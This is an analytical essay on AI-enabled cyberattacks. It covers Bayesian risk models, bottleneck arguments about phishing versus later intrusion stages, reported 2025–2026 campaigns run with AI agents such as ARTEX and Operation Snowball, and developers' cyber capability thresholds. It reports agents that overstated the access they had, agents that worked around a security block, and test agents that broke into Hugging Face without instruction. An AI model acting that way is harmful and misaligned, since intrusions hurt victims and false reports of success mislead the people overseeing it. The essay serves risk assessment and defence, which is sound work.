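The foothold formula takes success rates as inputs. Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose estimating them with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows show which quantities affect which others. Each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of AI-written phishing emails are credible, compared with 40% of other phishing emails, and that employees open 30% of credible emails and 10% of the rest. The chance that an employee opens the email is then 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 26% with AI and 18% without. Analysts can also use the Bayesian network to reason backwards from an outcome. If an employee opened an AI-written email, the probability that it was credible rises from 80% to 92%. Analysts can combine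 test results, incident data and expert opinion in one Bayesian network, and update it when new evidence arrives.

Jackson and colleagues sketch such a network for phishing, with nodes for factors such as the model's command of language and the company's mail filters. It ends at whether an employee opens a malicious email, so it can't test the argument, which is about what happens much later. An extension would need nodes for whether the attacker gets a usable login, whether anyone follows it up and whether the intruder reaches other machines. The second is hard to model because it depends on how many other footholds the attacker has, not just on this email. Jackson and colleagues present their network only as an illustration, and they acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning AI test results into probabilities.

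The most ambitious attempt to supply numbers comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built Bayesian networks for nine kinds of attack, from an amateur who diverts invoices to a state that spies on a government. In each one, the expected yearly harm is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

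For example, if 100 groups each make ten attempts, and each attempt has a 2% chance of causing $1 million of damage, the expected harm is $20 million. An attacker has to succeed at every necessary tactic, such as initial access and lateral movement, so an attempt's chance of success is found by multiplying the probabilities of success at each tactic, given success at the one before.

This structure treats bottlenecks differently from the foothold formula. When quantities multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the harm, so better phishing always increases the harm, however busy the crew is. A shortage of labour affects the result only if the experts allow for it when they estimate attempts or success rates. The stages differ in how much they can improve. A step that already works 90% of the time can improve by only a ninth, while one that works 10% of the time could improve tenfold. AI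 can therefore add most at the steps where attackers usually fail. The skills are still complements, because doubling the success rate at two steps quadruples the harm.

Nine human experts estimated the effects of AI on ransomware attacks against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts. The estimates cover both the best AI systems of autumn 2025 and a system that could solve every task in two sets of hacking tests.

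At the 2025 level, seven of the nine scenarios became more harmful. Invoice fraud by amateurs had the largest relative increase, while expected harm from ransomware against large companies fell below the level without AI. These results are weak evidence that phishing is the more dangerous skill to automate, because the invoice scenario doesn't include lateral movement, and a large increase on a small baseline may amount to less money than a small increase on a large one. The AI of 2025 could also write good emails but could seldom take over a network, so the four premises would lead us to expect roughly this rise in simple fraud without a rise in the harder attacks.

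The estimated fall in expected harm for large companies is probably not real. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Such ranges leave out the rare, very costly attacks that raise the average, so the estimate can fall even if AI makes no difference.

The paired ransomware scenarios are a little more informative. With AI, the estimated number of groups attacking small companies rose, while the number attacking large ones (up to a few thousand employees) hardly changed. The freight company is bigger than that. At the higher level of AI, the estimates of total harm rose well above the 2025 level. The simulated experts often wrote of narrow bottlenecks that would make attackers much more capable once AI got past them. This fits the argument, but the language model simulating them may have repeated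 reasoning from its training data.

To find out where AI made the most difference, Murray and colleagues compared the logarithms of each factor's increase. If AI doubled the number of attempts and quadrupled the success rate, attempts would account for a third of the combined effect. No factor dominated across the nine scenarios. Among the tactics, their summary lists initial access, execution (running malicious code) and impact (the damage itself) as gaining most, while their detailed results also include lateral movement and privilege escalation. The pattern varied too much between scenarios to support ranking entry above later stages or the reverse.

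Human and simulated experts can be compared only on the small-company scenario. Their estimates of success probabilities differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of the numbers of attackers and attempts and of the damage were up to 70% lower. The humans sometimes expected an increase in total harm more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. The two groups therefore disagree most about volume, which the foothold argument depends on. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the same caution should apply to the differences between scenarios.

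### Buying access and hiring skill

Criminals don't need every skill themselves. In one scenario that Murray and colleagues modelled, an initial access broker (one to three people with about $10,000) collects logins through phishing and sells them. In another, a group of the same size buys logins to steal data. The ransomware groups in their scenarios have about ten experienced people and $1 million. These figures are assumptions about typical attackers, not market prices, but they suggest that assembling a crew able to take over a network costs far more than getting a foothold in one.

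The trade in access weakens premise 3. A group that can work on only 20 of its 50 footholds may be able to sell the other 30, so *C* should stand for the capacity of all the buyers. If they have time for 200, tripling the supply of footholds raises the total from 15 intrusions to 45. If the buyers are also short of skilled people, the additional footholds mainly lower the price. Steady prices as supply grows would suggest that buyers have spare capacity, while falling prices would suggest a glut, unless the quality of the logins had also declined.

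But the same trade makes phishing AI less valuable to the many criminals who can already buy access from a broker, because uplift is the improvement over an attacker's other options. The near-instant handoffs in Mandiant's data suggest that some brokers and buyers already work together smoothly.

Hiring raises *C* directly, so it is the more serious objection to premise 2. If skilled intruders were easy to hire, labour would never be short for long. But a new recruit takes a share of the proceeds and may be incompetent or a police informant, whereas an attacker can run fifty copies of an agent at once without sharing incriminating secrets with more people. Automating the later stages therefore helps less where skilled help is easy to find, and helps most when attackers have money or footholds but no criminal contacts.

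### Attackers with skill to spare

A state intelligence service may resemble the large crew in the table, with many skilled people and too few ways in. Phishing would then be its bottleneck, which is an exception to the argument. Even so, cheap automated phishing wouldn't necessarily help it much. The service usually wants to get into a particular ministry or company, and fifty footholds elsewhere are no substitute. It needs the email most likely to work, which in the German field experiment was the human-written one, and it can easily pay an expert to write it. A model that wrote better emails than the state's own staff would change this.

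For state espionage, the simulated experts used by Murray and colleagues expected 2025-level AI to mislead skilled operators or slow them down. They lowered several factors only slightly, but the factors multiply, so the expected harm fell a lot. That estimate is weak evidence because it has the same statistical fault as the one for large companies. A skilled state can also get in through a zero-day, and an AI system that finds one may ease the state's shortage of footholds more than any phishing email would.

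### Many small frauds or a few large breaches

The argument is about serious harm to a large company, so someone who cares about total losses could accept all four premises and still worry more about phishing. According to Jackson and colleagues, the FBI received 193,407 complaints about phishing and the related offence of spoofing in 2024, with reported losses of just over $70 million, or about $360 per complaint. Losses from business email compromise, which the FBI counts separately, are far higher, at $3 billion for 2025.

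If a network takeover costs a company $20 million (an invented figure), the loss equals that reported in about 55,000 average phishing complaints, or 500 diverted payments of $40,000 each. An AI system that enables 1,000 more of these diverted payments would then cause twice the losses of one that enables a single additional takeover. Which type of attack adds more to total losses depends on how many of each the system enables, and no one has a reliable estimate of either number.

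Adding up the losses also hides the difference between a thousand separate frauds and one disaster with the same total cost. If the disaster halts operations at a port or hospital chain, it harms people whose losses never appear in the company's accounts. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find rare, extreme events hard to estimate, and suggest that decision-makers may want the probability that losses exceed a certain amount instead of an average. By that measure, the later skills matter more, because phishing by itself rarely causes a loss above the threshold.

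### When defenders are overloaded, and when they adapt

More phishing could also help a busy crew by distracting defenders. Security staff who have to investigate hundreds of reported emails may miss the one account that an intruder is using. If this raised the success rate of the crew in the example from 30% to 40%, tripling the footholds would raise completed intrusions from six to eight without any agent. Agents could strain defenders more, since they can attack many companies in the same week, and those companies may all call the same few incident-response firms. Jackson and colleagues suggest measuring how long defenders take to contain an attack, but they don't estimate how that time changes as defenders' workload grows. The effect could be large, which is a reason not to treat success rates as fixed.

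Defenders will also adapt. Jackson and colleagues cite a test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.25% of phishing emails and flagged no legitimate ones. A filter that good in daily use would leave attackers with few footholds again. But they warn that many AI-based detectors are expensive to run and fragile, and the German university's security systems missed almost every email in the field experiment. Murray and colleagues left new defences out of their estimates because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, so their figures for future harm are too high if companies catch up.

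The same bottleneck determines how useful each attack and each defence is. When the small crew has 50 footholds and no agent, a mail filter that halves the footholds prevents no intrusions, because 25 is still more than the crew can use. Measures inside the network that halve the crew's success rate prevent three of its six intrusions. With an agent and 150 footholds, the same filter cuts completed intrusions from 19 to 11.5, and halving both success rates cuts them to 9.5. A company that faces only human intruders therefore gets more from segmentation and tight permissions than from better mail filters, while one that faces capable agents needs both.

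## How much real attackers have handed over to AI agents

How soon companies will need both kinds of defence depends on how much of an attack criminals and spies already leave to AI agents. The evidence is uneven, and most of it comes from security companies that found an attacker's server or AI developers that noticed misuse of their models. Each sees only part of an attack. The cases are easier to compare if we ask, for each one, who chose the target, how the attacker got in, which stages the AI performed, where people stepped in, and what harm has been confirmed.

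### Anthropic's two cases from 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal, tracked as GTG-2002, who had used Claude to extort 17 organisations. Anthropic concluded that criminals, who had mostly asked models for advice, were now using them to carry out attacks. This criminal used Claude to break in and to work out how much to demand. Once agents handle a group's intrusions, extortion work could limit how much the group can do, but here Claude did some of that work too.

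The second case, GTG-1002, was an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group behind it, which used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. People set the objectives. According to Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, the agent did most of the reconnaissance, exploitation, lateral movement and data collection, largely with familiar open-source tools. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

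Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* repeats Anthropic's estimate that the group automated 80 to 90% of the operation. The estimate refers to tactical work, the individual actions in an intrusion. An agent performs thousands of small actions that no human would bother with, so counting actions exaggerates the labour saved. If the estimate did hold for hours of labour, people would have done only a tenth to a fifth of the usual work on each target, and a crew that once had time for 20 footholds would have time for 100 to 200.

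The agent also reported access it did not have and presented public information as an important discovery, so people had to check whether stolen logins worked and which findings deserved attention. If the checking doubled the human work per target, the same crew would have time for 50 to 100 footholds. That is still a large gain, and it would disappear only if checking the agent's work took nearly as long as doing it by hand.

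### Four days in Taiwan and two weeks in Europe

The strongest claim of autonomy concerns an attack on a Taiwanese government network. Dream, an Israeli security company, found that suspected China-linked attackers used eight AI agents against the network over four days in early July 2026. According to the published accounts summarised in Security Arsenal's *China-Linked APT Deploys 8 Autonomous AI Agents Against Taiwan Government Network* (2026), the agents broke in, took over accounts and stole data, while people only assigned the task and supervised.

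If Dream is right, this was very close to an end-to-end attack. But the claim rests on one company's investigation, and how the attackers got in remains unclear. Security Arsenal thinks, based partly on earlier Chinese attacks on Taiwan, that the agents abused existing accounts. "Minimal human oversight" is also vague, since it could describe an operator who reads a progress report once a day or one who approves every move to a new machine.

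Operation Snowball is better documented, because the attacker left the agent's working files open on the internet. The security company Malbear Labs found them and published its analysis on 8 November 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agent spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations whose systems the provider hosted. The files included more than 70 session transcripts, which give an unusually clear record of what the person and the agent each did. The person chose the range of addresses to attack, put three internal machines off limits, asked about some of the flaws the agent had listed, and otherwise sent messages as short as "Go on" and "Stop".

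The agent ran on DeepSeek Flash, a cheap Chinese model. It got in through a flaw in Cisco's telephony software that Cisco had fixed in August, then used two older flaws, from 2020 and 2013, to gain control of more machines. When security software blocked one of its attempts, it changed its approach without being told to. AISI's agents had done similar things in simulated networks, but this network was real and at least some of its defences were working. It was still far from a hardened target, because the company had left a flaw from 2013 unpatched.

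The attack's harm is less certain than its method. The transcripts show the agent extracting dozens of sets of credentials and a healthcare organisation's directory data. The agent also reported reaching subscribers' billing records and millions of patient records. After the false claims in GTG-1002, an agent's own report of success needs outside confirmation, but Malbear's account doesn't establish whether any victim confirmed the agent's claims. It also doesn't establish how much data left the network or whether the agent got into all 13 hosted organisations.

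In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 agents took part. No malicious operator had told them to break in, so the incident is evidence of what agents can do but not of how much work attackers have delegated to them.

### ARTEX

Many of the autumn's attacks used ARTEX, a penetration-testing framework that a developer known as Autumn-27 published in July 2026. Penetration testing is the authorised practice of attacking a client's systems to find their weaknesses. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* explains that ARTEX contains no AI model. The user connects a model, and ARTEX gives the model a command line, a planner that divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents, and a shared record of what they find.

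The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that attackers had used it since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, manufacturers and others. Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI considers ARTEX particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services left unreviewed for years. The freight company probably has several such systems, including whatever its hauliers use to submit invoices.

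Autumn-27 withdrew the code on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version are still circulating. In early November, researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* notes that nobody knows how many belonged to criminals. By late November, Microsoft had named several Chinese and North Korean groups that used the framework, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using*.

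Most attackers in the FBI's analysis ran ARTEX on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, partly because these models are cheap. The most capable models in AISI's tests were American. Attackers' results with ARTEX in 2026 are therefore probably a poor guide to what they could achieve with a model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra.

The best-known ARTEX campaign went through a supplier, ConnectWise, which sells software to firms that manage other companies' computers. ConnectWise's backup service has broad access to customers' tenants, their separate areas within Microsoft's cloud. In October, a Chinese state-aligned group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used stolen credentials belonging to ConnectWise's applications to sign in to those tenants. A customer could lose control of its accounts even if no employee clicked a link and all its own servers were patched.

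It is hard to tell how much the AI contributed. All of the group's more than 151,000 attempts to guess passwords failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. The stolen credentials worked, but nobody has explained how the group got them. The security company Huntress saw the sign-ins go through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which suggested an ordinary script with a list of targets. The agents also did reconnaissance and changed accounts and administrators' roles inside some tenants, which would be harder to script because each customer sets up its tenant differently.

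A single attacker, apparently after money, used ARTEX to find and break into weak services at South Korean financial firms in September and October. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* describes two of these services, one that lets brokers check on loan applications and one for employees who work on their phones. The attacker also asked Claude to help find buyers for the stolen data. Unusually, the evidence of harm comes from the victims themselves, with two banks reporting breaches that affected 25,000 and 40,000 people. In a separate case, South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of which involved ARTEX, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. The gang had stolen about 8.2 million records.

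**Vapor Panda** is the security company CrowdStrike's name for a Chinese espionage group that attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days from one ARTEX installation. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that a person chose the targets and gave instructions at important decisions. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a copy of a mail server's directory that people had collected in 2022. It contained keys that the organisation had probably never replaced. The agent used them to read mailboxes, where it found part of what it needed to reach the internal network.

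CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a human intruder typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike*. That is about 38 times as many, but an agent can waste many commands on a hopeless approach, so the gap in actual progress was presumably smaller. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times the limit in AISI's tests on The Last Ones. At the price AISI paid for DeepSeek V4-Pro, that would cost about $17. Vapor Panda may have used a different DeepSeek model, but a state could easily afford even ten times that amount.

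The largest numbers in these campaigns often refer to attempts, or to successes that nobody has confirmed.

| Campaign | Widest figure | Better-supported figure |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectWise's customers | More than 2,250 tenants with attempted sign-ins (Microsoft) | More than 300 tenants with successful sign-ins (Huntress) |
| South Korean banks | Number of organisations unconfirmed | Data on about 67,000 people stolen (FBI) |
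| Vapor Panda | About 140 organisations compromised, some with only moderate confidence (CrowdStrike) | Nine organisations with confirmed activity after entry (CrowdStrike) |
| Operation Snowball | Millions of patient records within reach (the agent's own reports) | Dozens of sets of credentials extracted (Malbear) |

Some news reports treated all 2,250 attempts as successful access, but the FBI's statement, quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), mentions only "attempted authentication". For Vapor Panda, the two figures put the success rate between about 4% and 70%. The lower figure probably leaves out victims whose networks CrowdStrike couldn't examine. This range is too wide to tell whether a realistic value for *a*, the agent's success rate in the earlier formula, is close to the invented 10% or far above it.

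Researchers also disagree about how much skill these attacks required. The FBI warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on many targets. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group called the Vapor Panda campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated hackers, whereas Meyers considers the group already sophisticated and thinks AI mainly let it attack hundreds of organisations at once. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this*, a study of how attackers use AI, found that an attacker's skill largely determines how much the AI helps. Beginners could assemble tools that technically worked but couldn't take them further. The cases fit this finding fairly well. An attacker working alone could steal data from neglected bank services, while the intrusion into the Greek government network depended on material that an experienced group had kept for years.

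### Agents before entry and agents after it

Attackers differ in which stages they delegate to AI. In November the security company Kaspersky described a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand through a database server, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. They then installed a program that took orders from an AI system on their own server.

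The AI agent secured its access and examined the first machine within two minutes, then spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later it moved to other machines, collected credentials and exported a database in less than an hour. Gaining control of administrators' accounts took three to four days, but the phases with published times add up to only about six hours. The agent may have spent much of the remaining time waiting for people. In this case, it quickly did the work after entry that is scarce according to the argument about bottlenecks.

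Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found that a Chinese-speaking attacker had used an agent running on DeepSeek to look for targets and flaws, find exploits and launch attacks without human help. But the damage that Unit 42 could confirm came from the attacker's manual exploitation, so the agent apparently added little to the result. Counting the stages that AI performed "without human intervention" would still rank this attack above Kaspersky's case, where the agent contributed much more.

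### Google's findings in September and November

In its report for the third quarter of 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. It had, however, seen AI agents work unsupervised for long stretches, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*. In one case, an attacker who had already broken into a company's cloud systems gave an AI coding assistant a set of instructions. The assistant planned, built and ran a campaign that stole thousands of credentials from other organisations in less than six hours, dealing with technical problems as they came up. But a person had set the goal, and somebody still had to use the stolen credentials after the campaign ended.

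Google's statement is hard to reconcile with Dream's account of the attack in Taiwan in July. Google may not have known about that attack or may not have accepted Dream's evidence. It may also define "fully autonomous" more strictly, excluding attacks that people supervise.

In November, Google reported that attackers had automated both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". They used a system called exploit_agent, which turns patches for web applications into attacks. According to Help Net Security, Google found it on an exposed server that also held stolen data. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, and a note in the settings described the system as a pilot.

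Google's finding covers the steps from a published patch to a working attack. It doesn't show who chose the French websites, what happened after each break-in, or who decided which data to steal. The server also contained scripts for guessing passwords and for keeping access to hacked websites, but that doesn't prove the agent used them without being told to. A compromised website also isn't necessarily a route into its owner's internal network, because many organisations have another company host their sites. In the same month, iTnews reported Nambiar's view that there was still no evidence of fully autonomous hacking.

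Even so, the automated part is large. In Google DeepMind's estimates, weaponization, delivery and exploitation made up 54% of the cost of an attack. Exploits for known website flaws cost much less than the weapons in that sample, but an operator who no longer has to do any of this work can spend all their time on the victims that the system breaks into.

### Speed at the expense of stealth

Google's analysts conclude that, for now, frameworks such as ARTEX "trade stealth for velocity". The frameworks' rapid requests and the code they leave behind make them easier to notice than a careful human. During the attack on ConnectWise's customers, almost 98% of password guesses hit account lockouts. A slower attacker might have triggered fewer lockouts, although each guess would still have been unlikely to work.

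Noise protects a company only if somebody responds in time. Suppose an agent begins attacking the freight company at three in the morning and gains administrator's rights in under three hours, as in the FBI's fastest cases. The monitoring software may raise dozens of alerts, but by the time security staff arrive at eight, the agent will have had those rights for at least two hours. A night shift or automatic blocking could stop the attack in response to the same alerts. Meyers also says in Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* that companies can still detect these attacks if they can see what is happening on their systems and monitor them around the clock.

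This trade-off suits some attackers better than others. A criminal who wants to copy a database and leave loses little if the company notices the next day, but a spy who hopes to read a ministry's mail for months loses the main benefit of the intrusion. In Mandiant's data, the median espionage intrusion went undetected for 122 days, which an agent sending 1,500 commands an hour is unlikely to match. Yet spies are among the most eager users of ARTEX. They may accept losing most of their footholds because they can attack 200 organisations at once, or they may use the agents to get in and then continue by hand. Google expects the tools to become stealthier as models improve, which would remove the trade-off.

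### What a sustained campaign requires

None of these attacks lasted for months without people. Ee, Rosen and colleagues, in *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, a 2026 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, ask what a system would need in order to do that. They set the bar at roughly what ten experienced hackers could do in several months with up to $1 million, which is also the size of the ransomware crews in the scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled. Besides breaking in and moving through networks, such a system would need:

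- servers and software to run on, and the ability to replace them
- a way to coordinate many copies of itself
- a steady supply of computing power and money
- the ability to keep going after defenders discover part of the operation
- the ability to improve its methods over time

A human operator can supply several of these, so an agent working for a criminal group needs fewer of them than one working alone. An agent could be extremely dangerous to the freight company even if it depended on a person to rent its servers and pay its bills.

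Coordination is the best established of the five. ARTEX already divides work between planners and workers, and Dream counted eight agents in Taiwan. There are also early signs that attackers are automating how they get computing power. Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents stealing keys to commercial AI services and using those services to search for more keys, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. Amazon could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved outside its decoys. Mandiant investigated thefts of AI access in which the charges passed $100,000 in a single day.

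The security company Symantec captured the instructions for an agent meant to run on hijacked AI services and take up to 100,000 actions without approval. The instructions covered finding targets, breaking in, stealing credentials and mining cryptocurrency, which would bring in money without negotiation. But Infosecurity Magazine notes that Symantec's decoy did not run the agent's tools, so it is unknown whether the agent could do everything its makers intended.

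The cases fall furthest short on endurance. Operation Snowball lasted a little over two weeks, and its operator kept checking in. The Chinese intruders who stole the security-clearance files of millions of Americans from the Office of Personnel Management, in a breach disclosed in 2015, spent months inside federal networks. Ee and colleagues think that systems able to run such campaigns alone may be possible by the end of the decade. They extrapolated from abilities that doubled every seven or eight months, and AISI has more recently estimated considerably faster growth. But a test such as The Last Ones doesn't require an agent to find its own servers or recover after losing them, so rapid progress on it may not carry over to those tasks.

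Human attackers also find it hard to sustain campaigns. Just Security cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who found that Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion, as the attackers used up the resources they had prepared. This suggests that even a major state can run short of skilled labour when attacking many targets quickly. The bottleneck argument may therefore apply to states more than it first seems, at least in wartime.

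### How often phishing was the way in

Phishing plays little part in these cases. The agent in Operation Snowball entered through a software flaw. The attacker in South Korea used weak online services, Vapor Panda used flaws and old leaked keys, and the attackers in the Kaspersky case used a database server, while exploit_agent attacks websites directly. The theft of ConnectWise's credentials remains unexplained and could have begun with a phishing message, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* reports that Storm-0940 usually gets in by guessing passwords or exploiting internet-facing applications.

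The clearest exception is a suspected North Korean group that Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. It targeted cryptocurrency companies using fake recruiters with AI-generated photographs. The recruiters sent people to a fake meeting site and got them to run a malicious script. Once inside, the group changed the settings of employees' AI coding tools so that opening a tool would install more malware. AI clearly helped with the deception, but Google doesn't establish that an agent handled the conversations or the later stages.

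About a fifth of ordinary intrusions begin with deception, so a handful of cases would include one or two on average. Finding only one is therefore no sign that attackers with agents avoid phishing. The sample is also biased against phishing. ARTEX is a tool for finding technical weaknesses, and people who choose it presumably want to attack that way. Researchers found several of the other cases by coming across an attacker's server, where scans and exploits leave plenty of evidence. A criminal who has a chatbot write one good email and then logs in with the stolen password leaves much less. Google saw one Chinese espionage group ask AI models for both exploits and spear-phishing messages, so at least one group is preparing both.

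Criminals can also succeed without using AI agents at either end of an attack. The FBI's *Silent Ransom Group Impersonating IT Personnel through Social Engineering* (May 2026) warned law firms about extortionists who pose as IT support by phone and email. They usually take data through legitimate remote-access software, and sometimes they send someone to the office. The employee who lets them in can often already open the valuable files, which leaves little technical work to automate. An AI system that could hold a convincing phone conversation would probably be more useful to such a group than one that could take over a network.

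## How AI developers define dangerous cyber capability

Before releasing a model, an AI developer has to decide which of these skills call for stronger safeguards. Most large developers publish a framework for this decision. The frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back until those safeguards are in place. Developers' cyber thresholds differ in the skill a model must have, the target it must be able to attack, the attacker it helps and the harm that could follow.

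The table below summarizes the thresholds of six developers. OpenAI's come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Meta's from the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (2026). The other four come from two comparisons, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). All six companies belong to the Forum, an industry body. The Forum's wording dates from January 2026, and Anthropic replaced its policy the following month, so the Anthropic row shows the older text.

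| Threshold | Skill | Target | Attacker | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removing bottlenecks, for example by automating whole attacks or the use of flaws | "Reasonably hardened", for whole attacks | Not specified | More attacks of existing kinds |
| OpenAI, Critical | Zero-day exploits without human help, or novel end-to-end attacks | Hardened | Not specified | A new kind of threat |
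| Meta, Cyber 1 | Substantial contribution to a network compromise | Security typical of its class | Not specified | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Finding and exploiting zero-days | Popular current software | Not specified | As for Cyber 1 |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Scaling up fraud, extortion and scams | People and organisations | Not specified | As for Cyber 1 |
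| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Enhancing or automating sophisticated attacks | Not specified | Not specified | Destruction |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Uplift in high-impact attacks | Not specified | Not specified | Additional harm at "severe scale" |
| Amazon, Critical | Finding new, valuable flaws and automating their exploitation | Not specified | Moderately skilled | Not specified |
| Microsoft, High | Help with zero-day chains, complex malware or other methods | Includes critical infrastructure | Low to medium skill | Severe disruption or destruction |
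| Microsoft, Critical | Exploiting major flaws, or novel attack strategies | Hardened, for novel strategies | Low-skilled, or expert and well-resourced | Not specified |

OpenAI, unusually, puts a figure on the harm it wants to prevent. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If each takeover of a company's network cost the victim $20 million, the hypothetical figure used earlier, an attacker would need 10,000 takeovers to do $200 billion of damage. Ruining the freight company would fall far below OpenAI's threshold, but a model that let criminals ruin thousands of such companies could reach it.

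### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Under OpenAI's framework, a model has High cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. For example, it might automate end-to-end attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases such a model.

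A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. A model qualifies as Critical if it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach a High rating for cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' scores on a capture-the-flag exercise had risen from 27% to 76% in about three months. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It confirmed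 the Critical rating on 1 September, mainly because of Astra's exploits.

On 5 November OpenAI also gave a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for vetted security researchers, Mehraj reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI had rated the previous version High. It says GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

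OpenAI's explanation of Astra's rating matches the zero-day condition, and The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* gives the same explanation for GPT-6 Cyber. A model can therefore be rated Critical even if it can't move through a company's network. Astra's later success on AISI's hardened range is closer to the second condition, but the agents started inside that network and faced no human defenders.

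The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but did not itself specify them. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, strengthened its protections and judged them sufficient for release 25 days after its first warning. It initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework, but the conditions OpenAI applied to Astra in September were still those of the 2025 text.

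### Meta's lower bar for the target

Meta changed its definition more than OpenAI did. The first cyber outcome in version 1.1 of its framework (Meta, 2025) was the automated end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network secured to best-practice standards, such as one with every patch installed and multi-factor authentication in use. The AI had to complete the whole attack, including entry, privilege escalation, lateral movement and theft, quickly or for much less than such services cost on the black market.

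Under version 2, the network need only have the security typical of its class, and the AI need only contribute substantially to the compromise. The attack must take significantly less money or time than would be feasible without frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models). It must also cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, which Meta doesn't quantify.

The change of target matters because few companies meet the 2025 description. Many patch slowly and leave some accounts without two-factor authentication. A model that could take over the freight company might not have met Meta's old test, because the company was too easy a target.

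Meta's version 2 moved from completing an attack to contributing to one, but this was a limited change because its High level in 2025 already covered models that gave significant uplift without enabling the whole attack. The Critical level in 2025 was for models that would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario. In version 2, a substantial contribution is enough for either level. A model is rated High if the contribution comes from releasing it, and Critical if it could come from continued development.

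Meta also softened the labels for its response. The label for a High model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and the one for a Critical model from "Stop development" to "Develop with mitigations". The practical difference may be modest, because the old rules also allowed Meta to proceed once it had reduced the risk. But under the new labels continued work is the default, even though the definition now covers more models.

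### Phishing as a contributor and as a harm

Meta now lists four example skills that could enable a network compromise. One is scaled spear-phishing, which it describes as writing highly targeted messages on a massive scale "with a high success rate". The others are autonomous offensive operations, malware that adapts to avoid detection, and mapping complex networks much faster than a professional. In 2025, Meta's only example for network compromise was solving complex capture-the-flag tasks at an expert's level.

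The new list treats phishing as a means of entry that can make a larger attack cheaper. This is compatible with the bottleneck argument that better phishing helps attackers who are short of footholds. It also fits the lower bar for how well defended the target must be, since a stolen password is much more useful at a company that doesn't always require a second factor.

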